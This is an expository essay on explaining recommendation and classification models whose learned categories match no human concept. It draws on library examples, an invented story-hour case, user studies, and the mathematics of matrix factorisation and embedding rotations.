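# Explaining recommendation and classification models whose categories are not human concepts

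## Learned categories, human concepts and explanations

A recommender is a computer model that ranks items for a person, such as books for a library member. A classifier assigns a person or an item to one of several classes, for example a benefit claim to "pay" or "check further". Programmers build both kinds of model by supplying many past examples rather than writing rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples well.

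Training of this sort favours whatever patterns help prediction, so a model may come to treat some people or items alike on a basis that nobody chose. Such a grouping is a *learned category*. Many learned categories match a *human concept*, a category that people share, can name and can reason with ("crime novel", "pensioner"), but others do not. When a model's output depends on one of these others, it is hard to explain because people have no word for the grouping. In a library, the result may be a puzzled reader, but when a public authority uses a classifier to decide about people, someone may lose a benefit for a reason that no official can explain.

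### What the models take in and put out

A recommender can work with very little information about books or readers. In *Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation*, Wilten, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for public libraries' web catalogues from loan records that held a user number, a title number and the time of checkout. They favoured recent loans and left out users with fewer than 10 or more than 50 loans a year, which left 125,069 loans of 52,596 titles by 5,539 people. The model learned only from who had borrowed what, without ratings, genres or facts about the readers, and produced a ranked list of titles for each person.

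Wilten and colleagues tested the lists by hiding about five loans for each of 100 users and counting how many of the hidden titles appeared in the users' top tens. About 2% of the titles in the top tens were hidden loans. The researchers attribute this to the size of the collection, since any reader borrows only a small fraction of the books that would suit them. On a looser measure that gives credit for similar books, the model did modestly but clearly better than random choice.

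A classifier takes a description of one case, such as a photograph or a claim form, and assigns the case to a class, often by first computing a score between 0 and 1.

Recommendation and classification models commonly represent a person or an item internally as an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. The numbers work like map coordinates, so people or items that the model treats as similar lie close together. For example, three invented readers might have the embeddings (0.9, 0.1) for Ana, (0.8, 0.2) for Ben and (0.1, 0.9) for Cleo. The straight-line distance is about 0.14 between Ana and Ben and about 1.13 between Ana and Cleo, so a book that Ben borrowed is a better guess for Ana than one that Cleo borrowed. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers. Training sets their values, and nobody decides beforehand what each number should stand for. An internal dimension without a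 given meaning is called a *latent*. A learned category often appears as a region where many embeddings lie close together.

### HAMLET: clusters without subject headings

A library project ran into the difficulty of naming such regions. In 2017 Andromeda Yelton, a software engineer and librarian, trained a neural network (a model made of many simple connected functions) on graduate theses from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The collection had reached 50,825 theses when she described the work in *HAMLET* (2019), a chapter for librarians. The tool's name, HAMLET, stands for "How about Machine Learning Enhancing Theses?". It was experimental even when it was new. *Hamlet* (2018), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the research centre where Yelton worked, calls it "extremely in alpha", and the heading of the project's code page, *How About Machine Learning Enhancing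 Theses?*, describes it as a pilot. HAMLET is now dated, and its algorithm, doc2vec, predates today's large language models.

Doc2vec relies on the assumption that words used in similar contexts probably have similar meanings. If one sentence in the training text describes Avram as important to library science, and another has Ranganathan's name in the same position, the algorithm moves the two names closer together, although nothing in it represents that both were people. Doc2vec also adds an identifier for the document to the context of every word. This gives each thesis its own coordinates and places theses that use words in similar ways near one another.

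The distances were often useful. For Buzz Aldrin's 1963 thesis on orbital rendezvous, the ten nearest theses all came from his own department, and most dealt with spacecraft control and orbital navigation. When Yelton uploaded the Wikipedia article on strong and weak typing, a topic in programming, the results included a 1969 thesis on software from the Department of Meteorology, which nobody browsing the computer science theses would have found.

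None of these neighbourhoods came with a subject heading. MIT's records contained no suitable headings, because most author-supplied keywords were so specific that they fitted a single thesis, and department names were too broad, with 9,625 theses under electrical engineering and computer science alone. Even with richer records, doc2vec would have produced only positions. A cataloguer makes a heading and then files works under it, whereas in HAMLET the neighbourhoods formed first and a person could choose to name them later.

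Yelton even writes that neural networks "do not produce categories". That is true of HAMLET, which has no built-in boundaries. Any thesis can be the centre of its own neighbourhood, and someone has to decide how near another thesis must be to belong to it. We can speak of a learned category in such a model only if a person draws a boundary around a region or a later step treats everything in the region alike, as when a classifier gives it all the same class.

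Some clusters were easy to name. Yelton read through the titles of theses in aeronautics and astronautics and found one group about the performance of compressors and another about composite laminates under stress. In other cases, she reports, even experts cannot attach a meaning, because "the clusters don't map to human concepts". This is a practitioner's remark, and the chapter contains no count of such clusters and no test in which experts tried to name them.

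A case from Yelton's blog complicates the remark. She mapped an early version with 43,331 theses, reducing its 52 dimensions to two. Biochemistry had its own region, architecture was tightly packed at one extreme, and linguistics was on a small island. One cluster, far from everything else, mixed departments at random, and she looked at the titles for a long time without finding a pattern. She then opened the original documents and found that almost all were older theses, poorly printed or typewritten, which the text-recognition software had garbled. People have a concept for garbled text, but nobody would look for it among subjects. An expert may thus fail to name a cluster because of where they looked. Yelton also warns that dots that touch on the map may be far apart in the original 52 dimensions.

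### The category, the label and the explanation

The garbled theses show the difference between a learned category, its label and an explanation of one result, which people often confuse. The learned category is the set of theses that the model placed together. The label is "the island of terrible OCR", a name Yelton gave the cluster afterwards and the model did not use in its calculations (OCR, optical character recognition, is the software that turns scanned pages into text). An explanation of one result is narrower, such as why HAMLET lists one particular thesis among the nearest to another. Terrible OCR in both theses might be the reason, but they might also share a topic, so a correct label for the group is not enough to explain that pair.

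The same gap exists in the public-library prototype. Wilten and colleagues present books in rows headed by, for example, a genre, a subject or an author, none of which the model had in training. The software takes the five titles that the model ranks highest for a reader and the five that the reader borrowed last, counts their genres, subjects and authors, and makes headings from the most frequent ones. Then it fills each row with matching titles. A heading such as "Thrillers" correctly describes what the books in the row have in common, but it does not explain why the model ranked a book highly for the reader. In the version that balances several aims, only nine of the 15 books in a row come from the model's list, and the software adds the other six from the wider collection for novelty or contrast.

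Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines tools that describe the inner states of language models in English. One common method splits a state into parts, and its training rewards parts that can be used to rebuild the state, whether or not a person can interpret them. A person or another model then names each part by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The usual check is whether the name predicts when the part will be active. A name can pass this check even if it describes something that merely occurs alongside what the part does, and such a name may fail when the data change.

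Their broader claim is that a sentence can identify an inner state without describing what the state does, much as a barcode identifies a book without containing any of its contents. They support this with argument rather than a new experiment. The claim seems to apply to any label that somebody attaches to a learned category after training, including "terrible OCR".

### Faithful and plausible explanations

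An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the model's output, and *plausible* if it sounds right to its reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits faithfulness to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) quotes their later account of plausibility as being convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct or whether the interpretation is faithful".

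*LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives a simple example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation cites whiskers and a tail as the reasons a model identified a cat in a picture, while the model may have relied on texture patterns. A faithful explanation can also be implausible if the actual basis for the model's output strikes people as absurd, which is likely when a learned category matches no human concept.

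The temptation to settle for plausible explanations is strong in recommenders, because even an explanation that isn't factual can persuade people to accept a recommendation. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) takes this finding from earlier work, and its experiment deliberately includes explanations with no true information about the user's taste or how the recommendation was made. According to *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025), researchers have long judged explanations by how well they persuade or satisfy users, and have often neglected whether they reflect the model. When developers use customers' reviews as a stand-in for explanations, the results can be odd. One sample output in *FIRE* (2025) begins by saying that the supposed speaker is no big fan of Mel Gibson. The output is fluent but doesn't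 indicate why the model ranked the film where it did.

User studies measure whether an explanation is plausible and useful, but not whether it is faithful to the model. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), 326 people each judged three film recommendations. Some saw no explanation, while others saw text that a language model had written from the recommender's workings, from the person's own history or from both. They answered questions such as whether the explanation supported their decision and fitted their preferences. To assess faithfulness, a researcher has to test the model itself, for example by altering a user's history and checking whether the recommendation changes. Even that evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. The various tests also rest on different assumptions, so they may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

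### Who asks for an explanation

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts what people affected by a decision want to know with what the system's developers want to know. An affected person may ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time, while developers want to know whether the system works as intended. The discovery about garbled scans was an excellent explanation for Yelton as a developer, and she concluded that a retrained network should take scan quality into account. It would have been of little use to a student looking for something to read on orbital mechanics.

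Staff have different needs. A librarian has to answer readers' questions at the desk. A caseworker has to decide whether to follow or overrule the model's output, and so needs signs that the output may be wrong in that case.

An auditor asks whether the basis of a model's decisions is lawful and defensible. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that a description of the model's rules is not enough to answer this. The auditor must also learn why the model has those rules, which requires looking at how the developers built it, including the options they considered and dropped.

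### Three kinds of learned category

Selbst and Barocas also supply terms for describing the rules of whole models, and these terms work for single learned categories too. Some categories match a human concept. Some are *nonintuitive*, meaning people can state them but cannot make sense of them. Others are *inscrutable*, meaning they are too complex to describe briefly.

HAMLET's clusters on compressors and on linguistics match human concepts, and a short label for each conveys most of what a reader needs. Such matches are seldom exact. The linguistics cluster on Yelton's map also included a handful of theses from brain and cognitive science, one of them on intonation, while the philosophy theses were elsewhere, even though MIT has linguistics and philosophy in one department. This grouping arguably matched the concept of linguistics better than the department names did.

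Selbst and Barocas illustrate nonintuitive categories with an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which style of shoe to advertise to a person based on the fruit that person most often eats at breakfast. Anyone can understand the rule, but no story connects fruit with shoes, so people cannot judge whether the rule is sound. It is nonintuitive rather than counterintuitive because people have no expectation for it to contradict. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. A library model's grouping of loans by time of day would also be nonintuitive. Such a grouping is plausible, since Inderscience (2026) describes a book recommender for university libraries that uses "borrowing rhythms" among its signals.

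With inscrutable categories, people cannot even state the rule. Selbst and Barocas test for this by asking whether a person can work out mentally what the model will do with a given input. This is easier when the rule is linear, monotonic or continuous, and when it has few variables. In a linear rule, each further crime novel on a reader's record adds the same amount to a score. In a monotonic rule, the amounts may vary, but further crime novels always move the score in the same direction. In a continuous rule, a tiny change in input never causes a sudden leap in output. People can picture at most three dimensions, and the early HAMLET had 52. No one can mentally simulate a rule that lacks the first three properties and uses dozens of variables. Griffey, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Libraries* (2019), the collection that includes Yelton's chapter, writes of millions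 of interrelated weights in a neural network.

A model may also learn features that match no human concept. Selbst and Barocas gave this possibility little weight in 2018, because the models used for credit and similar decisions relied mostly on expert-designed variables, such as length of employment. A recommender that learns all its features from loan records has no such variables.

The description has to be brief, because anyone can describe a category at length by listing its members or printing every number in the model. People may also reclassify a category as they learn more about it. Yelton's stray cluster looked inscrutable from the titles, but when she opened the files, she found that it matched a concept any archivist has.

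## A library example: loans grouped by time of day

Grouping loans by time of day is nonintuitive and simple enough to work through with numbers. The library, its readers and all the figures are invented, but the kind of data is ordinary, since the public-library prototype's loan records also included checkout times.

Suppose a branch library has records of 1,000 loans, 200 of them picture books. The library trains a model to predict what people will borrow, and in training the model puts the loans made on Tuesdays between 16:10 and 16:50 in their own group.

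| Time of loan | Loans | Picture books | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesdays, 16:10 to 16:50 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| All other times | 920 | 140 | 15% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Three quarters of the loans in this window are picture books, so the model gives picture books a score of 0.75 for everyone who borrows then and 0.15 for everyone else. The window is a category the model learned without any data on readers' ages, their children or events at the library.

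Tom, an adult without children, borrowed a crime novel at 16:20 one Tuesday, so his loan is one of the 20 in the window that were not picture books. When he next opens the catalogue, it recommends picture books, and he asks a librarian why.

### Three explanations for one recommendation

The librarian could tell Tom that the model recommends picture books to anyone who borrows a book between 16:10 and 16:50 on a Tuesday, as he did. This explanation is faithful, and Tom can check it by borrowing his next novel at 18:00. But it doesn't explain why the time of a visit should be related to what he wants to read.

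A catalogue is more likely to display something like "You like picture books". Most people would find this plausible, because they expect recommendations to follow their tastes. It is plainly false for Tom. A parent who borrowed in the same window would probably believe it, but it would be just as unfaithful for her, since the model used the time of her loan, not her taste.

The librarian may also know that story hour ends at 16:10 on Tuesdays, and that parents and small children borrow picture books on their way out. This gives a reason for the pattern, and Tom can see why the recommendation does not suit him. However, the reason comes from the librarian. The model was never given the library's timetable, and it would have made the same recommendation if the loans had clustered for any other cause.

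### What happens when story hour moves

Now the library moves story hour to Thursday mornings, ending at 11:10, but does not retrain the model. Families start coming on Thursdays instead. Of the next 80 loans in the Tuesday window, only 12 (15%) are picture books, the same share as at other times.

The time window is still a faithful explanation, because anyone who borrows at 16:20 on a Tuesday still gets picture books. A person who knows only this explanation can predict the model's output perfectly but can't tell that the recommendations have become bad. If the library retrains the model on new loans, the window will probably shift to Thursdays between 11:10 and 11:50, making the old explanation false.

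The explanation "You like picture books" gives Tom the wrong expectations both before and after the move. The picture books disappear from his recommendations if he comes at 18:00, and no number of crime novels borrowed at 16:20 would remove them. The explanation would lead him to expect picture books whatever time he came, and to think he could get rid of them by borrowing more crime novels.

The story-hour explanation lets Tom correctly predict what the families will do but misleads him about the model. He would expect the model to stop recommending picture books once story hour had moved, but it continues. While story hour was on Tuesdays, this explanation and the time window implied the same recommendations, so nobody could have told them apart by checking the model's output against the old loans.

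The librarian can give both explanations: "This suggestion is based on the time of your loan. Most books we lend at that time are picture books, probably because story hour has just ended." This answer distinguishes what the model used, what the loan records show and what the librarian infers. Staff who know that the recommendation depends on story hour also know to retrain the model when the timetable changes.

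### Windows that look meaningful by luck

Some windows have no story hour behind them. Suppose that the model also examines short windows of 10 loans each, and that every loan has a 20% chance of being a picture book, whatever the time. Such a window will hold two picture books on average. If X is the number of picture books in one window, the probability that luck alone brings it to five or more is

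P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k), summed over k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.033,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of 10. This is unlikely for any one window. But if the model examines 60 windows, about 60 × 0.033 ≈ 2 of them will reach five picture books by luck, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

Real loans would probably produce more of these false patterns, because the calculation assumes that loans are independent. One parent who takes home five picture books fills half of a 10-loan window in a single visit. Luck could not plausibly explain the large Tuesday window, though, where 60 of the 80 loans were picture books and chance would give about 16.

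Someone could also find a reason for the lucky windows. If one of them falls at 13:00 on a Thursday, perhaps parents come in after nursery closes. This explanation is as plausible as story hour, so plausibility is weak evidence that an explanation is true. A better test is to check a prediction that follows from the explanation. If story hour causes the Tuesday pattern, the share of picture books should fall in any week when the library cancels the event. The pattern in a lucky window will usually disappear in new data, because the next 10 loans at that time again have only a 0.033 chance of including five picture books.

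### When a description becomes an explanation

If the librarian had told Tom that he was in "loan group 17", this might have been true, but he would have learned nothing from it. A description arguably becomes an explanation only when a person can use it to draw a contrast, predict the effect of a change, or make a challenge.

People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. An explanation that answers "why this and not that" is called *contrastive*. Tom wants to know why he got picture books and not crime novels. The time window explains this, because readers who borrowed crime novels at 18:00 did not get picture books. But Tom may also ask why that time goes with picture books and not with gardening books, and then the explanation has to mention story hour.

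Tom can also challenge an explanation based on the time of his loans. He can object that he comes at 16:20 because his shift ends at four, which has nothing to do with his taste, and the librarian could then remove the time of day from the model's inputs. If he objects to "You like picture books" instead, the librarian will search his history for picture books to delete and find none.

The time window therefore explains how the model arrived at its output, which story hour does not. But the window only describes the pattern in the loans, and story hour explains why that pattern exists. Before judging an explanation, we need to know whether the person was asking about the model's output or the loans.

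In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends a test that also relies on prediction. He calls an explanation interpretable if the person subject to a decision can understand it, often in everyday terms of beliefs and desires. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that mattered most to the majority, and they don't ask for scans of the members' brains. Zerilli argues that if we accept such reasons from people, we should by default accept them from a model that does a person's job.

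In his view, reasons of this kind are often good enough because they are brief and predict well. A brief explanation lets a person understand why the model made a decision. They can then check the explanation by using the factors it cites to predict other decisions. If those factors were really at work, the predictions should be clearly better than chance. Prediction alone is not enough, since someone could run a copy of the model and predict every decision without understanding any of them. But an explanation that is both brief and predictive does not have to be complete, or even match the model's inner workings.

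Zerilli's clearest example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. We can treat the model as if it believed that snow indicates a wolf, without claiming that it has beliefs. This short explanation gives anyone who knows that snow is not part of a wolf a reason to reject the decision.

The time window passes Zerilli's test, but Tom's case is harder to judge than the wolf's. The time of a loan is good evidence about most people who borrow in that window, but poor evidence about Tom. Zerilli accepts that we can know a system's reasons and still not know what to make of them. He cites a medical model that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Like story hour, the aggressive treatment is a third factor that explains a strange correlation. When nobody can find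 such a factor, a reviewer cannot tell whether the decision was justified, although Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss the finding just because it is counterintuitive.

Zerilli tolerates explanations that cite information the model never had, more than the loan example suggests we should. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, and an explanation cites race. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable as long as it predicts the scores accurately. By the same reasoning, he would have to accept "story hour" as an explanation in the loan example while the event was on Tuesdays. But such an explanation can pass every test on existing data and then fail without warning when circumstances change. Zerilli could reply that it would then no longer predict accurately and so no longer pass, but by then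 people may have relied on it for months.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan raises a more basic objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so it is hard to say whether any technique has achieved it. She would rather discuss the goals it is supposed to serve, such as making sure decisions are justified and do not discriminate.

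A partial reply is that Zerilli applies the word "interpretable" to explanations and not to models, which makes it testable. The librarian can give Tom a sentence and see whether he can then say which loans would lead to picture books, without settling whether the loan model itself is interpretable. But an explanation that is brief for a librarian may be too much for a child, and "better than chance" is not a definite standard. Zerilli proposes that explanations of models should predict no worse than those that human decision-makers give, but he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well the human explanations predict. Krishnan's advice is still useful, because we can ask, without using the word "interpretable", whether an explanation helps Tom make a challenge.

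### What library users and librarians want explained

For *User Perspectives on Personalized Account-Based Recommender Systems*, Hahn interviewed nine students at the University of Illinois between February 2018 and February 2019. All were interested in using their library accounts through the library's mobile app. He showed them printed screenshots of the app's recommender and asked a fixed list of questions, which took no more than 30 minutes.

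Nearly all the students wanted to know more about how the system chose its recommendations. One suggested labeling every book with a reason, such as "recommended because you searched". Another thought that openness could distinguish the library's service from Amazon's. But most also opposed having their searches mined and did not want the library to share their information unless they had opted in. They were comfortable with recommendations based on a book's popularity and topics. These wishes conflict to some extent, because a system can only show "because you searched" if it uses people's searches.

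One student made a point much like Tom's, that the items they had clicked on were for a course and so might be the wrong signal for recommendations. Another student, by contrast, complained that catalogue results were too broad and wanted the system to know their searches and their major. The study had only nine volunteers, all at one university, so it can show that such views exist but not how common they are.

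The closest evidence about people's beliefs on how recommenders work comes from music streaming. In *Using folk theories of recommender systems to inform human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ridley (2023) looked for *folk theories*, people's informal ideas about how a system works, which guide how they behave towards it. Ridley recruited 19 Spotify users through Twitter, who filled in a survey and later gave interviews of about an hour.

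He found seven, and they often contradicted one another. Some participants believed that Spotify complies with what listeners do, others that it decides for them, and others that Spotify and its listeners hold a sort of dialogue. Participants also believed that Spotify surveils, exploits, hides information from and empathises with its users. In the survey, 95% rated "what I listen to" as very important to their recommendations, while 32% rated "what I'm feeling" as important or very important. People with such beliefs would probably accept "You like picture books" more readily than a true statement about Tuesday afternoons.

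Their interest in explanations varied just as much. Some participants had not noticed Spotify's short explanations or did not care about them. Others read lines such as "Because you liked…" to check whether the system had understood them. One wanted to "see what they have me pinned as", which amounts to asking for the learned category itself. Ridley concludes that surprise is not the only reason people want an explanation. People tolerate a good deal of data collection as part of the bargain, until in some situation their concern passes a threshold.

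Ridley's *Explainable AI*, an article for academic libraries, argues that users should be able to act on an explanation and contest it. He wants libraries to hold vendors to this through contracts and user agreements. He also favours explanation tools that are independent of the platform they explain, because a platform's own tool may be biased or even manipulative. These are one librarian's proposals, but the loan example supports the point about vendors. When an outside company supplies the model, the librarian can tell Tom about the time window only if the company discloses it.

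The national library of the Netherlands has supported a longer programme of research on recommenders, mainly on bias and diversity rather than explanation. *Responsible Recommenders in the Public Library*, a project of CWI, the Dutch research centre for mathematics and computer science, ran in partnership with the library from February 2022 to January 2026. At the start, Daniil (2022) wrote in *Ethical Recommenders in the Public Library Sector* that the project's question was whether recommenders in a library's loan system serve the library's social purpose.

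*Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at three Dutch public organisations, held between December 2022 and March 2023. Four of them worked at a library that the paper does not name, but its description fits the national library. The researchers asked each person to choose a diverse set of five from 15 items while thinking aloud. Each item had a title, a summary and a cover picture, and books also had the author's name and keywords.

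The library staff reasoned with human concepts. They commonly balanced genres, and one chose five books to show how LGBTQ life differs between cultures and periods. They also disagreed about values. Some were happy for readers to read only comics and manga, while others wanted to nudge them towards more demanding literature. A model trained on loans cannot settle this disagreement, and staff may not be able to express it in the model's categories.

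Other results from the programme show that a model's output can correlate with a fact missing from its inputs. Daniil and Hollink report on tests with a public dataset of book ratings in which American authors were over-represented, especially among popular books. Some of the algorithms recommended up to 80% American authors, although nationality was not among their inputs, because they favoured popular books and those were largely American. As with story hour, a person needed outside information to recognise the pattern.

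### Borrowing times as private data

A precise explanation can reveal too much about a library user. A record that Tom borrowed a book at the branch at 16:20 on a Tuesday shows where he was as well as what he borrowed. If the catalogue displays the time window next to a recommendation, anyone who shares his screen or account can see when he was there. A parent might not want a former partner to know that she visits the library at the same time every week.

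The precise explanation can also reveal what other people read. Suppose a small window holds 10 loans, four by Tom and six by one other person. The catalogue shows Tom that five of the 10 were picture books. He knows that none of his were, so five of the other person's six must have been. If he remembers who was standing next to him at the desk, he knows what that person borrowed, even though the explanation named nobody.

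A library can reduce this risk by giving a vaguer explanation, such as that a recommendation comes "partly from when you borrow". This is still true, but Tom can no longer predict exactly when the picture books will stop, and he has fewer specifics to challenge. The library could also refuse to show explanations for windows with only a few borrowers, or have staff give the details in person after checking who is asking. It may be simpler to leave loan times out of the model. The model would lose some predictive accuracy, but the library would no longer have to give an explanation that is itself sensitive.

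This matters in practice because libraries hold so much data of this kind. In *Bias in book recommendation*, a doctoral thesis funded by the Dutch national library, Daniil (2026) notes that libraries keep detailed records of their patrons' demographics and reading habits, which can number in the millions. Making recommendations fairer may require even more data. One library staff member interviewed by Vrijenhoek and colleagues saw this as a privacy problem, since matching books to readers' backgrounds would require the library to collect sensitive information about those readers.

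### Library recommendation in 2025 and 2026

Many libraries do not yet have a recommender that could treat Tom the way the invented one does. Wilten writes in *Designing a Well-Balanced Two-Dimensional Recommender System for Public Libraries* that not all recommendation products for public libraries offer personalised results. The staff in the Dutch interviews were dissatisfied with their own app's recommender because people could not find books that might interest them. They blamed this partly on how the library had organised its catalogue data.

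Danish public libraries use Booklens, which lists books related to a given book and shows every reader the same results. Daniil, Mollerup and Hollink (2026) audited the system in a conference paper, *Bias in Book Recommendation*. The abstract lists the system's inputs as loans, clicks, mood tags and the creator's name, and describes a test with 10,000 books of varying popularity and author nationality. In her thesis, Daniil reports that Booklens strongly favoured popular books and, as a result, under-represented authors of less common nationalities. Changing the settings reduced the effect but did not remove it.

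A system like this cannot use the time of Tom's visit to recommend picture books to him, but loans still influence which books it treats as related. If parents often borrow a certain crime novel along with their children's picture books, the system could treat the novel as related to picture books for every borrower. "People who borrowed this also borrowed…" would then be a faithful explanation, but a reader would need to know about the parents to understand it.

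Other tools recommend by theme instead of by loans. In 2025, OverDrive, which works with more than 90% of North American libraries, added a feature called Inspire Me to its e-book app Libby. Readers opt in and then type a request or start from titles they have saved. In Tech Brew's *Why this library e-book app is turning to AI*, OverDrive's chief executive, Steve Potash, says that the feature's language model uses only catalogue information and other data that the company controls. Libby's keenest users have had mixed reactions to the feature, and some are averse to AI.

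Potash also says that Inspire Me shows only books that are available immediately and are not on the *New York Times* bestseller list. A contrastive explanation may need to mention these filters. For example, a reader who asks for a thriller about secret societies may wonder why she got an unknown author and not Dan Brown. The reason is that the company filters out bestsellers. A list of matching themes would not explain this, since Dan Brown's book may match just as well.

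A trial by the library software company BiblioCommons (2026) went further in avoiding personal data by using no patron data. Over six months, the company and four American public libraries tested three uses of AI with Anthropic's Claude models. In one, a reader names a book they loved, and the system identifies its themes, tone and reading level. It then recommends titles from the catalogue and explains why each might suit the reader. This system was a prototype, and the account of it comes from the company itself. The company judged a different use, summarizing readers' comments, the most promising to develop for the public.

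Without loan data, such a tool cannot form a category like the Tuesday window, so its explanations use concepts that readers already use. Familiar concepts alone do not make the explanations faithful, as with the prototype's genre headings.

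## How recommenders and classifiers form their own categories

The librarian in the loan-time example could state the Tuesday window because the time of each loan was one of the model's inputs. Many recommenders have no such inputs, only a record of who borrowed or bought what, and their groupings are a by-product of compressing that record.

### Matrix factorisation

A common way to compress the record is *matrix factorisation*. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) cites the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, as proof that the method works better than older ones based on nearest neighbours. Matrix factorisation starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each title. In a library, a cell holds 1 if the person borrowed the title and 0 if not. The loan records behind the public-library prototype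 would make a table of 5,539 rows and 52,596 columns, or about 291 million cells. At most 125,069 of them (0.04%) would hold a 1.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that records of behaviour give little evidence of what people dislike. A reader may have a zero for a novel because she thought it looked dull, because somebody else had it on loan, or because she had never heard of it.

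The method then gives each person and each title an embedding of the same length. The model's score for a person and a title is the *dot product* of their embeddings, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If a reader's embedding is u = (2, 1) and a title's is v = (1, 3), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

Training searches for embeddings whose scores come close to the table. If x_ij is the cell for person i and title j, the usual objective is to minimise

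Σ (x_ij − u_i · v_j)² + λ (Σ |u_i|² + Σ |v_j|²).

The first part adds up the squared errors over the table. The second part penalizes large values, where |u|² is the sum of the squared numbers in an embedding and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could use extreme numbers to fit a handful of loans, and those numbers would predict the next loans badly.

One training method corrects the embeddings a little at a time. Suppose a reader's embedding is (0.5, 0.2), and the embedding of a title she borrowed is (0.4, 1.0). Their score is 0.40 and should be 1, so the error is 0.60. The method adds 0.1 × (error × title − λ × reader) to the reader's embedding, where 0.1 is the step size. With λ = 0.1, her embedding becomes about (0.52, 0.26). The method updates the title's embedding in the same way, with the roles swapped, and the score rises to 0.48.

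Repeating these steps over all the loans moves the embeddings of readers who borrow the same titles closer together. It can also do this for two readers who have no title in common, if other readers' loans link their books. With 20 numbers per embedding, the model would have about 1.2 million numbers to account for 291 million cells, so it cannot store each reader's loans separately and has to reuse the same patterns for many people. The families from story hour would probably end up close together because they borrow the same picture books, although the table records neither borrowing times nor the story hour schedule.

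The designer chooses how many numbers an embedding has. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a model with 20-dimensional embeddings on purchases of about 182,000 fashion products. They say they chose the number 20 arbitrarily, so it is not evidence that shoppers have 20 kinds of taste.

### Why the axes have no meaning of their own

A position in an embedding may not correspond to a trait that people would recognize. Koren and colleagues suggest that a dimension in a film model might measure something like quirkiness or depth of character development, but they also allow for "completely uninterpretable dimensions". There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the dimensions that seem to make sense.

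Picture the embeddings as points on a sheet of graph paper. If we turn all the points by the same angle around the origin, every number changes, but nothing that the model calculates does. Here is the earlier pair after a turn of 45 degrees:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reader u | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Title v | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) |
| Score | 2 + 3 = 5 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Sum of squares, for the penalty | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

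Rotating two vectors together preserves their dot product for any angle and any number of dimensions. A rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so (Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v. Setting v = u shows that lengths also stay the same. Both parts of the objective therefore keep their values, so training does not favor one rotation over another. The embeddings it produces depend on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values.

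Suppose a librarian had studied the original axes and named the first "crime" and the second "history". The reader has 2 for crime and 1 for history. After the turn, her first number is (crime − history) / √2 and her second is (crime + history) / √2. Nobody would have thought of these combinations as traits, but the model makes exactly the same recommendations. The librarian could still use "crime" to name a direction in the space, but she could not claim that the model has a crime axis, because an equally good version of the model has no such axis.

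Rotating the embeddings preserves the distances and angles between points, so readers who were neighbours remain neighbours. A learned category that consists of a region of nearby embeddings therefore stays intact, and rotation only invalidates axis-by-axis explanations of it.

In some designs even the neighbourhoods are partly arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, compare the usual objective with one that penalises only the product of the two sets of embeddings. Under the second, we can multiply the first number of every reader by 10 and divide the first number of every title by 10 without changing any score or the penalty. But this rescaling can change the *cosine similarity* of two titles, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which developers often use to judge how alike the titles are. Titles at (1,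 3) and (3, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.60. After the rescaling they are at (0.1, 3) and (0.3, 1), and it is 0.97. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues find a rescaling under which each item resembles only itself.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Different permitted rescalings produced very different pictures of which items belonged together. The usual penalty removes this freedom because rescaling changes the sum of squares, so the solution is unique except for rotation. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) instead proposes forcing every embedding to length 1 during training. That fixes the scale, but rotating the embeddings doesn't change their length, so the axes remain arbitrary.

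Other designs do restrict the axes. In *non-negative* matrix factorisation, no number in an embedding can be negative. This rules out the 45-degree turn, which would give the title a coordinate of −1.41. A 10-degree turn would still be allowed for this pair, since it gives about (1.80, 1.33) and (0.46, 3.13). The axes become fixed, apart from their order, only if the data contain enough extreme cases, such as readers who have a zero on every axis but one.

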